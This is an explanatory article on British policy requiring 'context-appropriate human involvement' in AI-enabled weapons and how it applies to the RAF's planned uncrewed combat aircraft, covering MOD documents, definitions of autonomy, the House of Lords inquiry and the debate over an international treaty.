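# British policy on human control of military AI and its application to uncrewed combat aircraft

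## What is the British policy, and which aircraft does it concern?

British policy allows the armed forces to put artificial intelligence (AI) into weapons, provided that people keep control of what those weapons do. The position dates from *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement in which the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) required "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets.

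The requirement applies on land, at sea and in the air. It is hard to apply to the combat drones that the Royal Air Force (RAF) plans to fly alongside its crewed fighters. A pilot in combat has little attention to spare for steering a second aircraft, so the drones will need software that lets them do much of the work without direct human control. The MOD has published no rule specifically for weapons release (the firing or dropping of a weapon) by these drones. Any account of what a person must decide if a drone is armed therefore has to draw on the general policy, the law of armed conflict and what the RAF has disclosed of its plans.

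### The aircraft

The RAF flies two crewed fighters, the Typhoon, which Britain builds with Germany, Italy and Spain, and the F-35B, an American stealth jet that can operate from aircraft carriers. Britain is developing another, Tempest, with Italy and Japan under the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). The Aviationist's *The UK’s £298B Defence Investment Plan At A Glance* (2026) puts the first flight of a demonstrator in late 2027. The RAF calls its new drones autonomous collaborative platforms (ACPs), which are uncrewed vehicles that show autonomous behaviour and work with other assets. The first, StormShroud, jams enemy radars to protect Typhoon and F-35B pilots. The RAF also plans a combat drone of the type Americans call a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). The MOD named it Storm Fighter in July 2026, as Thomas reported in *Will Storm Fighter suffer the same fate as Mosquito?* (2026).

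### The documents

The 2022 policy statement came out on the same day as the UK Ministry of Defence's much longer *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022). The strategy states the ministry's aim of becoming "the world's most effective, efficient, trusted and influential Defence organisation for our size" in AI. It sets four objectives: to make the organisation ready for AI, to adopt the technology quickly and widely, to strengthen the British companies and universities that supply it, and to influence how the rest of the world develops it. More than 200 AI research and development programmes were already under way in defence, which the ministry considered a promising start but far too little. One reason for its position was that officials expected new weapons to shorten the time available for decisions and often to demand a response faster than people can give one.

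The strategy divided responsibility for AI across the MOD. Head Office, the ministry's central staff, would set policy and targets, while the services and other business units would pursue the uses that suited them and do most of the delivery. Strategic Command, which then ran the capabilities that the services share, would make the results work together across the domains of war. Two specialist bodies would be responsible for overall coherence. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit would write the policy frameworks, including those on ethics and acceptable risk, and the Defence AI Centre, which began operating in April 2022, would lead on research, technical standards and shared tools. The Second Permanent Secretary, a senior civil servant, and the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces, would oversee all of this work. Each major part of the organisation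 had six months to respond formally, and the MOD promised to update the strategy after two years.

The UK Ministry of Defence needed a separate policy statement because it had made AI-enabled weapons an explicit ambition. In its strategy, the ministry conceded that military AI raises "profound issues", including bias, reliability and who answers for the outcome. Officials also argued that a clear ethical position would speed up adoption by giving engineers, companies and academics the confidence to take part. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body, had worked with the ministry for 18 months on a set of ethical principles and had helped it consult more than 100 people, according to CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022). That consultation gives less support to the rules on weapons than it might seem to, because the panel of outside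 experts who advised on the principles had no part in making the policy on lethal autonomous weapons, according to an annex to the 2022 policy statement.

Later documents connected the policy more closely to aircraft. In 2024 the RAF published its *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy*, which aims to make ACPs an integral part of its force by 2030. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) issued the current version of *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, better known as JSP 936 (Joint Service Publication), the directive that turns the 2022 principles into duties for MOD staff. The Strategic Defence Review of 2 June 2025 set a ten-year course under which, according to the House of Lords Library's summary, the army, navy and air force would all operate a mix of crewed and uncrewed equipment. In *The Defence Investment Plan*, published on 30 June 2026, the government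 committed four years of funding to the review, including £300 million for combat drones that it calls "autonomous fighter jets".

### Who decides

Ministers set the policy and answer for it in Parliament, but they seldom approve individual AI projects. Under JSP 936, a project with severe or critical ethical risk goes to the Second Permanent Secretary, and to ministers only by exception. The Second Permanent Secretary is also responsible for AI policy across the MOD, including the ethical framework.

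The RAF decides what it wants its drones to do, works out the tactics and trains the people who will use them. On operations, commanders limit where, when and what their forces may attack, and aircrew, whether in a cockpit or at a ground station, make the remaining choices within those limits. It is less clear how these people would share the decision to fire a drone's weapon. Air Vice-Marshal Lincoln Taylor, who signed the foreword to the Royal Air Force strategy as director of capability and programmes, counted "how to resolve debate on ethical and legal employment" among the questions still open in 2024.

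### The steps of an attack

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "decide". An air attack involves a series of tasks, and a person can control the result without doing all of them. Air forces divide the series differently, but a simple version has seven steps.

| Step | The task |
|---|---|
| Find | Detect an object or signal that might be a target |
| Identify | Establish what it is and whose it is |
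| Track | Keep its position up to date as it moves |
| Select | Pick it out as the thing to attack |
| Authorise | Give permission for the attack |
| Release | Fire or drop the weapon |
| Assess | Judge the result and whether to attack again |

British forces already give some of these tasks to machines. For its SPOTTER project, Defence Intelligence trained neural networks to detect and identify particular objects in classified satellite images. The software can monitor a site around the clock for changes, which helps analysts decide where to look first. The analysts remain responsible for the intelligence produced. SPOTTER does not release weapons, so a person sees its output, including any mistakes, before it can affect anyone else.

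As an example from the other extreme, the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) notes in its policy statement that a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles may need defences that can detect a threat and open fire faster than a human could react. A machine would then carry out every step from finding the target to releasing the weapon without a pause. People would have made their decisions earlier, when they set limits on what the system could do and chose to switch it on.

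An armed drone could fall anywhere between these cases. For example, one might be flying some distance ahead of a Typhoon when it picks up a radar signal. Its software matches the signal to a known type of air-defence radar and follows the vehicle carrying it. The Typhoon pilot sees two such vehicles on a display, rejects the one parked beside houses, picks the other and gives permission to attack. The drone launches the missile, and its camera records the impact for an analyst on the ground. The drone has found, identified and tracked the target and released the weapon, while people have selected the target, authorised the attack and assessed the result. If the drone also selected the target, the pilot would still give permission, but would be approving the software's choice, perhaps after looking at it for a few seconds, and might never be shown the vehicle beside the houses as an alternative.

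The RAF's strategy for autonomous collaborative platforms (ACPs) lists onboard sensing with automatic target recognition among its objectives, which covers finding targets and at least part of identifying them. The RAF also wants drones that can carry out assigned tasks without continuous human control. Neither objective specifies who selects the target or who authorises the attack. These steps could also happen in different places. The Ministry of Defence is spending £1.8 billion on a Digital Targeting Web, a network to connect what it calls "sensors, deciders, and effectors", so one aircraft might find a target, a headquarters might authorise the attack and a second aircraft might fire.

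International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs the attack however the tasks are divided. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

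These rules matter at different steps. Distinction depends mostly on identification and selection, where software that recognises shapes or signals may help a great deal. Proportionality matters most at authorisation, because somebody has to weigh the value of a radar as a target against the danger to the people living next to it, and that danger can change between permission and release. The MOD also lists necessity and humanity among its core principles. It accepts that using any weapon that fails to satisfy these core principles would breach international law, whether or not the weapon contains AI.

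### Remote control, automation and autonomy

People use "drone" for aircraft that work in quite different ways. One kind is the remotely piloted aircraft. Under the NATO definition that the Royal Air Force has adopted, its pilot flies it from a remote station and is trained and certified to the same standard as the pilot of a crewed aircraft. The British example is Protector, which the RAF is bringing in for surveillance and attack. The RAF has flown remotely piloted aircraft for nearly two decades and more than 145,000 operational hours, with a crew flying each one, so it has long experience of releasing weapons from aircraft with nobody on board.

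An automated system follows rules that people have written beforehand, and the outcome is predictable. The Australian air force's Air and Space Power Centre (2025) compares it to a script of if-then instructions and considers most of what flies today to be automated. The very small drones that British troops use to look around corners and over walls are automated in this sense when they fly a predefined path. The MOD called this mode "autonomous" in its 2022 strategy, but it is automation under the definition that the RAF later adopted. British officials have used the word "autonomous" loosely, so readers need to check what each machine does.

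In the stricter sense, an autonomous system works out its own course of action from what it senses, within a goal and limits set by people, instead of following a script. In JSP 936 the UK Ministry of Defence accepts that the overall activity of such a system may be predictable while its individual actions may not be. It adds that human oversight may still be present, so an autonomous aircraft can have a person watching it who is able to step in. The nearest British example is Brontanax, a prototype that BAE Systems' *First British Designed Collaborative Combat Aircraft Unveiled* presents as the country's first uncrewed autonomous CCA. When the company showed it at the Farnborough air show in July 2026, ground and flight tests were still to come, so for now "autonomous" describes its design rather than its tested performance.

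A single aircraft might take off by script, find its own way around a storm and then wait for a pilot's command before it fires. It is therefore more useful to ask how much autonomy a drone has in each step of an attack than whether it is autonomous.

The RAF's glossary includes a scale of autonomy. With "conditional autonomy", an operator selects the actions and the system carries them out under supervision, in specified conditions. A "highly autonomous" system makes its own decisions, but only in conditions that an operator has specified. A "fully autonomous" system makes its own decisions in all conditions, without supervision. When the MOD calls a weapon "fully autonomous", it uses a different definition, based on whether human involvement is adequate. For an armed drone, the important step is from conditional to high autonomy, because the pilot no longer chooses each action. Instead,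 the pilot, or a commander hours earlier, chooses the conditions, and the drone may meet a target that neither of them has seen.

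## What does "context-appropriate human involvement" mean?

"Context-appropriate human involvement" means that people must shape or limit what a weapon does, but how and when they do so depends on the weapon and its use. It does not require a person to approve every attack. In its 2022 policy statement, the UK Ministry of Defence gave two examples. People could supervise the weapon in real time, or they could control it through its operating parameters, the limits they set beforehand on where, when, for how long and against what it may act.

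The ministry did not specify which situations call for supervision and which for limits set in advance. It did argue that people can keep "satisfactory and rigorous human control" without constant supervision, and that insisting on such supervision may be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance". It gave the example of a hypersonic missile attack on a ship, whose crew would have to make its choices before the attack began.

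British forces have used air defences in much this way for decades. Phalanx, a short-range defensive system on Royal Navy ships, can reportedly track up to six targets at once. When a crew puts it in automatic mode, it detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles without immediate human supervision, according to *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, which Royal Holloway researcher Tom Watts sent to a House of Lords committee in April 2023.

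Missile defence is a fairly easy case, because an incoming missile carries nobody and few civilian objects resemble one. It is harder for software to identify military vehicles on a road, and mistakes there could kill civilians. The same two forms of human involvement are possible in both cases.

Other passages of the 2022 statement tend to favour keeping people closer to the decision. Officials made human-machine teams their default approach and wrote that "more autonomous" does not necessarily mean "more capable". They expected to gain most of the speed and accuracy they wanted without giving software "problematic levels of discretion or judgement". They also promised to decide the right form of human involvement case by case, as systematically as they review the legality of new weapons.

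### The five ethical principles

An annex to the statement sets out five principles for all military AI, from office software to weapons. Human-centricity requires staff to assess how a system affects people, including the targets of military action. Understanding requires the people who work with a system to know enough about it for their role. Those in charge must also look for unintended harms and reduce them (bias and harm mitigation), and show that a system is robust and secure (reliability).

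The remaining principle, responsibility, bears most directly on weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that the level of control will vary, but calls the ability to exercise human judgement over a system's outcomes "essential". It requires an account of how people control each system and where that control ends, and it forbids deploying a system without clear lines of responsibility. The duty holder, the person who answers for risks to life, should not accept a system unless satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risks. The duty holder therefore has grounds to refuse a weapon, but also has to judge how much control is enough.

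### From control to involvement

Earlier British promises used the word "control". By 2013 the government had told Parliament that its weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 (2013), a British campaign group, welcomed that commitment and proposed a stricter one, under which international law would require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The group soon complained, in *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems*, that the government had never explained what would count as human control. In January 2021 the Ministry of Defence (2021) was still assuring campaigners that no British weapon would be able to attack targets without human control.

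In June 2022, "involvement" replaced "control" in the main requirement. "Involvement" is broader because it includes, for example, an engineer who tests a missile's software but has no say in where it strikes. "Control" returned in 2024, when the United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* stated that context-appropriate human involvement "must result in meaningful human control", enough to satisfy British policies, ethical principles and international humanitarian law.

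Part of that test is circular, because the policies it requires forces to satisfy include the requirement for appropriate involvement. The legal part is independent, because IHL binds British forces regardless of the ministry's policies.

### The Lords inquiry

Members of the House of Lords began asking for more detail within months. In September 2022, one asked how the ministry planned to explain the phrase so that officers would know which weapons and uses were acceptable. Baroness Goldie replied for the ministry that officials were working on "further elaboration", as Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022) records.

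The Lords then set up a committee on AI in weapon systems (on 31 January 2023, according to Computer Weekly), which took evidence for much of the year. Lawyers and software engineers told members that AI could not weigh the complex circumstances of combat and probably never would be able to, according to another Computer Weekly report, *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told*. Their prediction was based on the software of 2023, which has improved a great deal since, so it now deserves less weight than their account of what an attacker has to consider.

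The committee published its report on 1 December 2023, after an inquiry that lasted ten months according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution*. Members wanted the government to put the slogan of the 2022 policy into practice and to win public confidence and "democratic endorsement" for autonomous weapons, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution*. They conceded that human control is hard to define. Whether it is sufficient could depend on the system's complexity and transparency, its operator's training, and when, where and for how long a force deploys it.

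Their recommendations covered more than the wording of the standard. They asked for human control at every stage of a weapon's life, above all when it selects and attacks targets, and for operators with enough training and confidence to override it. They also called for:

- official definitions of fully and partially autonomous weapons;
- legal reviews able to deal with weapons that go on learning after deployment;
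- an international agreement on autonomous weapons, and a ban on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons;
- published figures for military spending on AI, and more openness about the work of the ministry's ethics panel.

In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (February 2024), the Ministry of Defence agreed that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine and that operators need proper training, though not a software engineer's knowledge. It promised to publish the ethics panel's minutes and argued that weapons already fell within the panel's remit. It repeated its commitment to human political control of nuclear weapons but did not take up the proposed ban. It said AI spending was extremely hard to separate from the cost of larger programmes. It rejected the definitions outright. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly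 on military AI* thought the response merely confirmed a course already chosen.

### What counts as context, and what counts as involvement

The same response contains the fullest public explanation of the standard. "Context" covers a weapon's purpose, its physical and digital surroundings, the likely threats, the risks in how the system behaves, and the regulations that apply. The list ends with "and so on", so it is not exhaustive. In its UN submission later that year, the United Kingdom added "temporal factors", which presumably include how long a weapon operates and how quickly it must respond. These circumstances determine what people must do and when. The ministry did not say how to weigh one against another, for instance when a fast-moving threat calls for more autonomy but a nearby town calls for less.

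Human involvement happens wherever "authorised, suitably qualified and experienced people" use their judgement to influence, direct or limit a system's behaviour and its effects. The Ministry of Defence expects this at many points, and some of these people may work far from the unit that deploys the weapon.

Before a force uses a weapon, officials write policy, manage risks, test the system and train its operators. During use, commanders and operators follow a targeting process, set the system's parameters, monitor its performance and coordinate it with other forces in the area. Afterwards they report on what happened, investigate problems and update the system. The ministry calls this a layered approach and expects it to give commanders and operators an understanding of what the system can do and to place effective limits on the system.

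Each layer of human involvement has a different function. An investigation after a mistaken attack can only prevent later mistakes. Testing can show that software usually recognises a type of radar vehicle, but the testers will not know that a family is sheltering beside one on a particular night. Only people involved during the operation, or shortly before it, can take such facts into account. The ministry has not said how much of the required involvement must come from them.

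### Where the lifecycle idea came from

British officials developed this approach in Geneva, at the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, a forum for states under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In April 2018 the group's chair presented a diagram, which delegates nicknamed the "sunrise", showing the phases in which human control might matter. The phases were research and development, then testing and review, then deployment and command, and finally using a weapon or aborting its attack.

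Britain submitted *Human Machine Touchpoints* to the group's August meeting. Its subtitle, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, describes the paper as a British view of human control over "weapon development and targeting cycles", so it covered both the making of a weapon and its use. The paper proposed adding a phase for "national policies" at the start of the sunrise and one for "battle damage assessment / lessons learned" at the end, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The people who contribute to control would then include ministers who approve a policy years before an attack and analysts who study the damage afterwards.

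The charity UNA-UK noted that the paper also repeated Britain's view that existing law was sufficient, but welcomed Britain's willingness to discuss how states deliver and assure human control. In 2020 Britain published a second paper, on "the human role in autonomous warfare". Campaigners welcomed that too, and Article 36's *Letter to the UK government* urged ministers to use Britain's work on control to bring other states closer together. The government has since cited both papers as the source of its lifecycle approach.

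There is good reason to consider human involvement across a weapon's whole life, because an operator who has ten seconds to judge the output of badly tested software controls very little, even with a finger on the button. The risk of this approach is that many people become involved but none of them makes a real decision about the attack. The United Kingdom addressed part of this risk in its UN submission, which rules out shifting a commander's accountability onto developers. Developers must build something that the user can rely on, and once a force deploys it, the operators and commanders answer for what it does. This leaves open how much operators and commanders must know about a particular attack.

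### Which weapons has Britain promised not to build?

In 2022 the ministry said that the UK had no "fully autonomous" weapons and no intention of developing them. The UN submission defines these as weapons that lack context-appropriate human involvement or for which no human is responsible and accountable. The promise therefore rules out only weapons that Britain's existing requirement for human involvement already prohibits.

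The words about responsibility add little, because the United Kingdom maintains in the same submission that humans always remain responsible for the use of a system, however autonomous it is. If so, no weapon could operate outside human responsibility in law. The words might still apply to a force that had failed to establish who was in charge.

Britain's Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2, issued in August 2017 and since withdrawn, reserved the term "fully autonomous" for machines with "the ability to understand higher-level intent" that could decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. According to Watts, critics said that this definition was so technically demanding that perhaps no machine would ever meet it, and that it differed from definitions used elsewhere, which made it harder for Britain to lead the international debate. Article 36 objected, in *The new UK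 joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, that a promise to avoid such futuristic machines left the government free to develop weapons in which computers repeatedly choose the targets.

The Lords committee proposed a much lower threshold for full autonomy. Under its definition, a weapon is fully autonomous if, once activated, it can "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" without further action by the operator. A partially autonomous weapon would have some decision-making autonomy in tasks such as identification, classification and engagement.

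The Ministry of Defence feared that any official definition would become the starting point for a ban. It also argued that the committee's wording describes what a system could do at one stage of its life and ignores the controls around it. A weapon that people had prevented from acting autonomously might still fit the description. This is a fair criticism of a definition that depends on the word "can". But in March 2023 Britain had co-sponsored draft articles at the Geneva group with the United States and four other countries. The passage quoted by Article 36 (2023) defines "autonomous weapons systems" in almost the same words that the Lords later proposed for "fully" autonomous ones. Ministers refused to adopt the Lords' definition at home eleven months after Britain co-sponsored the articles.

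The Royal Air Force's glossary takes its scale of autonomy from a ministry taxonomy of October 2019. The scale's fourth level, below conditional, high and full autonomy, is operator assistance, where the system helps with a task and the operator stays in full control.

The 2022 AI strategy contains another spectrum, with human-operated and operator-assisted systems at its lower end. Breeze (2023), in *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence*, considered existing law sufficient for weapons at these two levels, which armed forces have used for decades.

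### One drone under six definitions

An invented case makes the differences clearer. A commander sends an armed drone to patrol a stretch of coast for one hour, with software set to attack a particular type of air-defence radar. The drone finds two matching radars, picks one and fires. Nobody has chosen that radar or approved the launch, although an operator could have recalled the drone by radio.

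| Definition | How it classes the drone | Why |
|---|---|---|
| British doctrine, 2017 | Probably not fully autonomous | It matches signals to a known type and need not understand anyone's wider intent |
| Draft articles co-sponsored by Britain, 2023 | Autonomous | It can select and attack with no further action by an operator |
| Lords committee, 2023 | Fully autonomous | The wording is almost the same as in the draft articles |
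| US Department of Defense, 2023 | Autonomous | It selects and engages targets by itself once activated |
| RAF glossary, 2024 | Highly autonomous | It makes its own decisions, but in conditions that a person specified |
| British policy since 2022 | Fully autonomous only if human involvement was inadequate | The area, the hour and the target type may or may not be enough |

The radio link makes no difference under the Lords' definition, since the drone can attack whether or not anyone uses the link. It might matter a good deal under British policy, because an operator who can see what the drone is about to do, and has time to stop it, is supervising it in real time.

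Under British policy, whether human involvement is context-appropriate depends on the surroundings. If the coast is empty and the radars are on a military base, the commander's limits might well be sufficient. If the radars are on trucks moving through a fishing port, the same limits might be far too loose, and the same aircraft with the same software would then count as a fully autonomous weapon.

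This is a reasonable way to regulate behaviour, since most weapons can be used lawfully in one place and unlawfully in another, but it works badly as a promise about what Britain owns. An inspector could examine every RAF aircraft and still not know whether Britain possessed a fully autonomous weapon, because that would depend on commanders' orders.

Another promise, about aircraft, has a similar problem. In the November 2022 edition of its air power doctrine, the ministry said that the UK had no armed autonomous aircraft and did not intend to develop them. Watts asked for clarification because the British military had ordered Switchblade 300 loitering munitions, small expendable drones that carry a warhead. Their manufacturer says that an operator must approve each strike, but company officials have also claimed that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today".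 In 2026 the government funded what it calls "autonomous fighter jets". The ministry declines to give the definition needed to tell whether an armed one would break the promise.

### Does the standard have a minimum?

Campaigners criticised the phrase as soon as it appeared. The UK Stop Killer Robots campaign's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”* said it "could mean almost anything" and amounted to the military telling the public to "leave it to us". The campaign's members, who include Article 36, thought it failed to say that people should control how long an autonomous weapon operates and over what area. They also wanted people to understand the weapon's target profile, the pattern of signals or shapes that will cause it to use force, because civilian objects may produce the same pattern. They objected that the government had not said whether a machine may identify human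 beings and fire on them automatically.

Drone Wars UK's *Fine words, Few assurances* criticised the government's motives as much as its wording. It called the ministry's approach to the hazards "conservative, unambitious, and lacking in commitment" and accused the government of wanting to keep its options open. Watts, addressing the Lords, asked for a working definition and more information about what operators do, but did not say that the British standard lacked a minimum. He also pointed to the record of air defence systems, where some operators changed from active controllers into passive supervisors as machines took over more of the work. On occasion, they seem to have lost track of the situation and of how the system was choosing its targets. Watts argued that such practices have already influenced what armed forces regard as an appropriate level of control. If he is right, a standard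 without a fixed minimum can weaken over time even if its wording stays the same.

The Ministry of Defence replies that one fixed rule cannot suit every weapon. In its response to the Lords, it suggested that a battle at sea or a high-speed air defence system might justify more autonomy than would be appropriate in a complex city. According to the United Kingdom's *Risk mitigation and confidence-building measures*, British diplomats had similarly argued to the Geneva group for rules tailored to each technology and how it is used.

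Some independent scholars accept the premise that human control should vary with context. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) found that attempts to write one formula for all weapons end up either too permissive or too restrictive. They counted the Dutch approach, in which commanders exercise control at the planning stage, among the permissive ones. British control through operating parameters can come close to that approach. Amoroso and Tamburrini instead proposed "if-then" rules that set the control required according to the weapon and the circumstances.

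The reply therefore refutes a demand for identical rules but does not answer most of the campaigners' objection. A rule that somebody must always set a time limit could allow different limits for different weapons, such as seconds for a ship's gun and an hour for a drone over open water. Similarly, a ban on attacking people would not automatically stop a ship from shooting down missiles.

Supervision can also have a minimum standard. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) listed three things that a human supervisor needs: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of doing so, such as a communication link. A government could require all three whenever it relies on real-time supervision, and require something else where supervision is impossible. British ministers could set such conditions and still treat the use of a weapon in missile defence differently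 from its use in a city.

The ministry argued in 2022 that limits imposed early risk being "arbitrary, constraining and habitually out-dated", because technology moves so quickly. It can also point out that IHL already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, so critics go too far if they mean that anything is allowed. Westminster Brief's *Autonomous weapons systems* records that when an MP asked in June 2025 whether the rules on autonomous weapons were adequate, Luke Pollard, then a defence minister, cited IHL and called compliance with it "absolutely essential". But IHL mostly concerns how an attack must be directed and what harm is excessive. Officials would still have to work out what a person must see, know or decide before an attack. The public policy sets no minimum for this that an outsider could use to show that human involvement fell short.

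### The American phrase

The United States uses a similarly flexible standard. Under Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense revised in January 2023, designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Watts considers this "ambiguous and possibly elastic" as well. The Americans have been more open about what their standard permits. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, a 2018 US paper for the Geneva group, describes the requirement as a deliberate choice to allow weapons that make "decisions" related to targeting. The directive also defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", so an outsider can tell which weapons it covers. Britain requires more on paper, since human involvement must extend over a weapon's whole life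 and result in meaningful human control, but it does not define an autonomous weapon.

### Pressure to change the standard

By May 2026 ministers were re-examining the policy, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. The 2022 statement applies to weapons that select targets themselves, and it allows people to control them through limits set in advance. It contains no rule that humans should always choose the targets, although the newspaper described the existing constraint that way.

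Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the paper that there must be a human in the loop, but also that forces need to be able to "take the human out of the loop when required". If he meant that nobody has to approve each attack, the present wording already permits that. The newspaper reported that some officials wanted to go further and make human involvement optional. That would break with the policy, because Britain calls a weapon that attacks without the appropriate involvement fully autonomous, and has promised not to develop one. Since then, a new government has "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI, according to *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026).

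## Why has Britain refused to support a legally binding ban?

British ministers have given several reasons, mainly that existing law already forbids the uses that worry people and that a treaty would restrain Britain more than its adversaries. Britain does accept other kinds of international rules. It has voted for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, helped to write a set of draft rules, and joined talks on an "instrument" whose legal force is still undecided.

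In December 2023, the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems asked the government to change its policy and seek "swift agreement of an effective international instrument". In it, states would set out what a weapon must do to comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), keep human moral agency at the centre, and prohibit weapons that did not meet these requirements. The committee thought Britain should lead the effort. The Ministry of Defence replied that IHL was already an "effective, proven and technology-agnostic framework", and promised only to remain an active and influential participant in the talks.

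### What supporters of a treaty want

The best-known proposal would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, so it is narrower than the word "ban" suggests. The ICRC has recommended a version of this two-tier approach since 2021.

The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that attack human beings, and those whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, with limits on their targets, duration and area of operation, and use near civilians. People would have to supervise them and be able to step in. In August 2026, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, again called for a legally binding instrument, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

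For example, an armed drone sent to attack air-defence radars in an empty desert for half an hour would fall into the regulated tier. The treaty would forbid sending the same drone to attack any enemy soldiers it found, even with no civilians nearby. It would also forbid a drone whose software kept changing in service until nobody could predict what it would attack.

### Existing law

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs an attack by an autonomous drone just as it governs an attack by a soldier with a rifle. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would break the law (Article 36) and to have lawyers available to advise commanders (Article 82). In its 2024 submission to the UN, the United Kingdom therefore saw "no gap in the application of IHL". It also argued that autonomy could protect civilians by giving commanders better evidence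 sooner.

Supporters of a treaty mostly agree that IHL applies, but many complain that it leaves too much for each government to interpret. IHL forbids excessive civilian harm, for example, but no article specifies how much a commander must know about a target that a drone will choose an hour later. Each state also reviews its own weapons, so two governments could examine the same drone and reach opposite conclusions. The Lords hoped that agreed criteria would reduce this problem.

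The ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to attack people would add a new rule to IHL, which permits attacks on enemy soldiers and does not explicitly require a human to choose which soldier to attack. Saying that IHL already applies therefore does not answer those who think it wrong for software to make that choice. The British government cannot easily dismiss their ethical objection either, because, as the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign pointed out, its 2022 policy accepts that ethical principles, along with the law, should help determine which uses are acceptable.

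Britain has accepted bans on particular weapons even though international humanitarian law already governed their use, including a 1995 ban on blinding lasers, a 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and a 2008 ban on cluster munitions. These precedents weaken the claim that general rules are enough. They are less useful as models for enforcement, because a weapon's autonomy lies mostly in its software and is harder for an inspector to recognise than a landmine.

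Russia makes a very similar case for relying on existing law. In a debate recorded by the UN General Assembly First Committee (2023), which deals with disarmament, the Russian delegate argued that IHL fully applies to autonomous weapons and needs no update. He added that such weapons could make fewer errors than human operators. Russia's agreement does not make the British arguments wrong, but the British government expects its potential adversaries to use these weapons irresponsibly, so it can hardly believe that existing law will restrain them.

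### Definitions

The ministry refused to adopt a domestic definition of autonomous weapons partly because it feared helping those who want a ban. It called the pressure for a ban a threat to British defence interests "at the worst possible time", given Russia's action in Ukraine. In a blog post quoted by Computer Weekly, Peter Burt of Drone Wars UK took this to mean that a definition would make Britain more vulnerable to Russian attack, and he questioned that claim.

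Ministers have a better argument against definitions based on what a weapon could do. An RAF drone might have software able to choose a target and fire, but the RAF could lock that function so that a pilot must approve every shot. A treaty that banned weapons for their capabilities might still ban this drone. The ministry called that outcome "an unacceptable constraint".

A two-tier treaty could avoid the problem, because the drone might count as an autonomous weapon and still be lawful, provided that the RAF followed the rules for the regulated tier. Negotiators could also base the bans on how forces design and use a weapon. This would be fairer to Britain's drone but harder to verify, because other states would have to trust that the lock stayed on, and a software update could remove it overnight.

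British officials also argue that definitions are hard to agree and soon go out of date. The Lords replied that other states and organisations had adopted "flexible, technology-agnostic definitions", and that not having one made it harder for Britain to take a full part in international talks. By then Britain had co-sponsored a definition abroad, in the draft articles of March 2023.

The claim that agreement is too difficult became weaker still on 5 September 2026, when 128 countries at the Geneva talks agreed a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The talks work by consensus, so Britain must at least have decided not to block the text. The text might still prove unsuitable as a legal definition, and because it was agreed for negotiation, the ministry does not have to adopt it at home. But ministers can no longer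 easily argue that states cannot agree on what they are discussing.

### Adversaries

The Ministry of Defence told the Lords that potential adversaries would use "international pressure and legal instruments" to hold back legitimate research in other countries while pursuing unsafe weapons themselves. It said Britain therefore needed "freedom of action" to develop lawful defences.

Russia's diplomatic record is evidence against the prediction that Moscow would see a treaty as a way to constrain Britain. If it did, it would have reason to promote one. But the Russian delegate told the UN General Assembly's First Committee in 2023 that his country opposed any legally binding instrument and any moratorium. Russia then voted against that year's UN resolution on autonomous weapons and the next one.

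The other prediction, that an adversary would stay out of a treaty or break it, is much more plausible. Russia never joined the ban on anti-personnel mines, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia. Some of the same countries have been wary of the UN's work on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the three Baltic states, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained on a resolution that Britain supported.

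How much a treaty would restrict Britain depends on its terms. The government has already promised, whatever Russia does, not to develop weapons that lack context-appropriate human involvement. A treaty that contained only this promise would not take away any weapon that Britain says it wants, but it would let other governments challenge Britain's judgement of how much human involvement is appropriate. The ministry has not given this as a reason for its opposition, but it would lose some of the freedom it has kept by declining to set a fixed minimum. A stricter treaty, such as one that included the ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to attack people, would rule out missions that British policy leaves open.

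Britain insists that every country developing autonomous weapons, or likely to develop them, take part in writing the rules. It therefore calls the consensus rule of the CCW, the convention under which the Geneva talks are held, "crucial". The rule allows any party to block a decision, so Britain's condition gives Russia a veto over how far new law can go.

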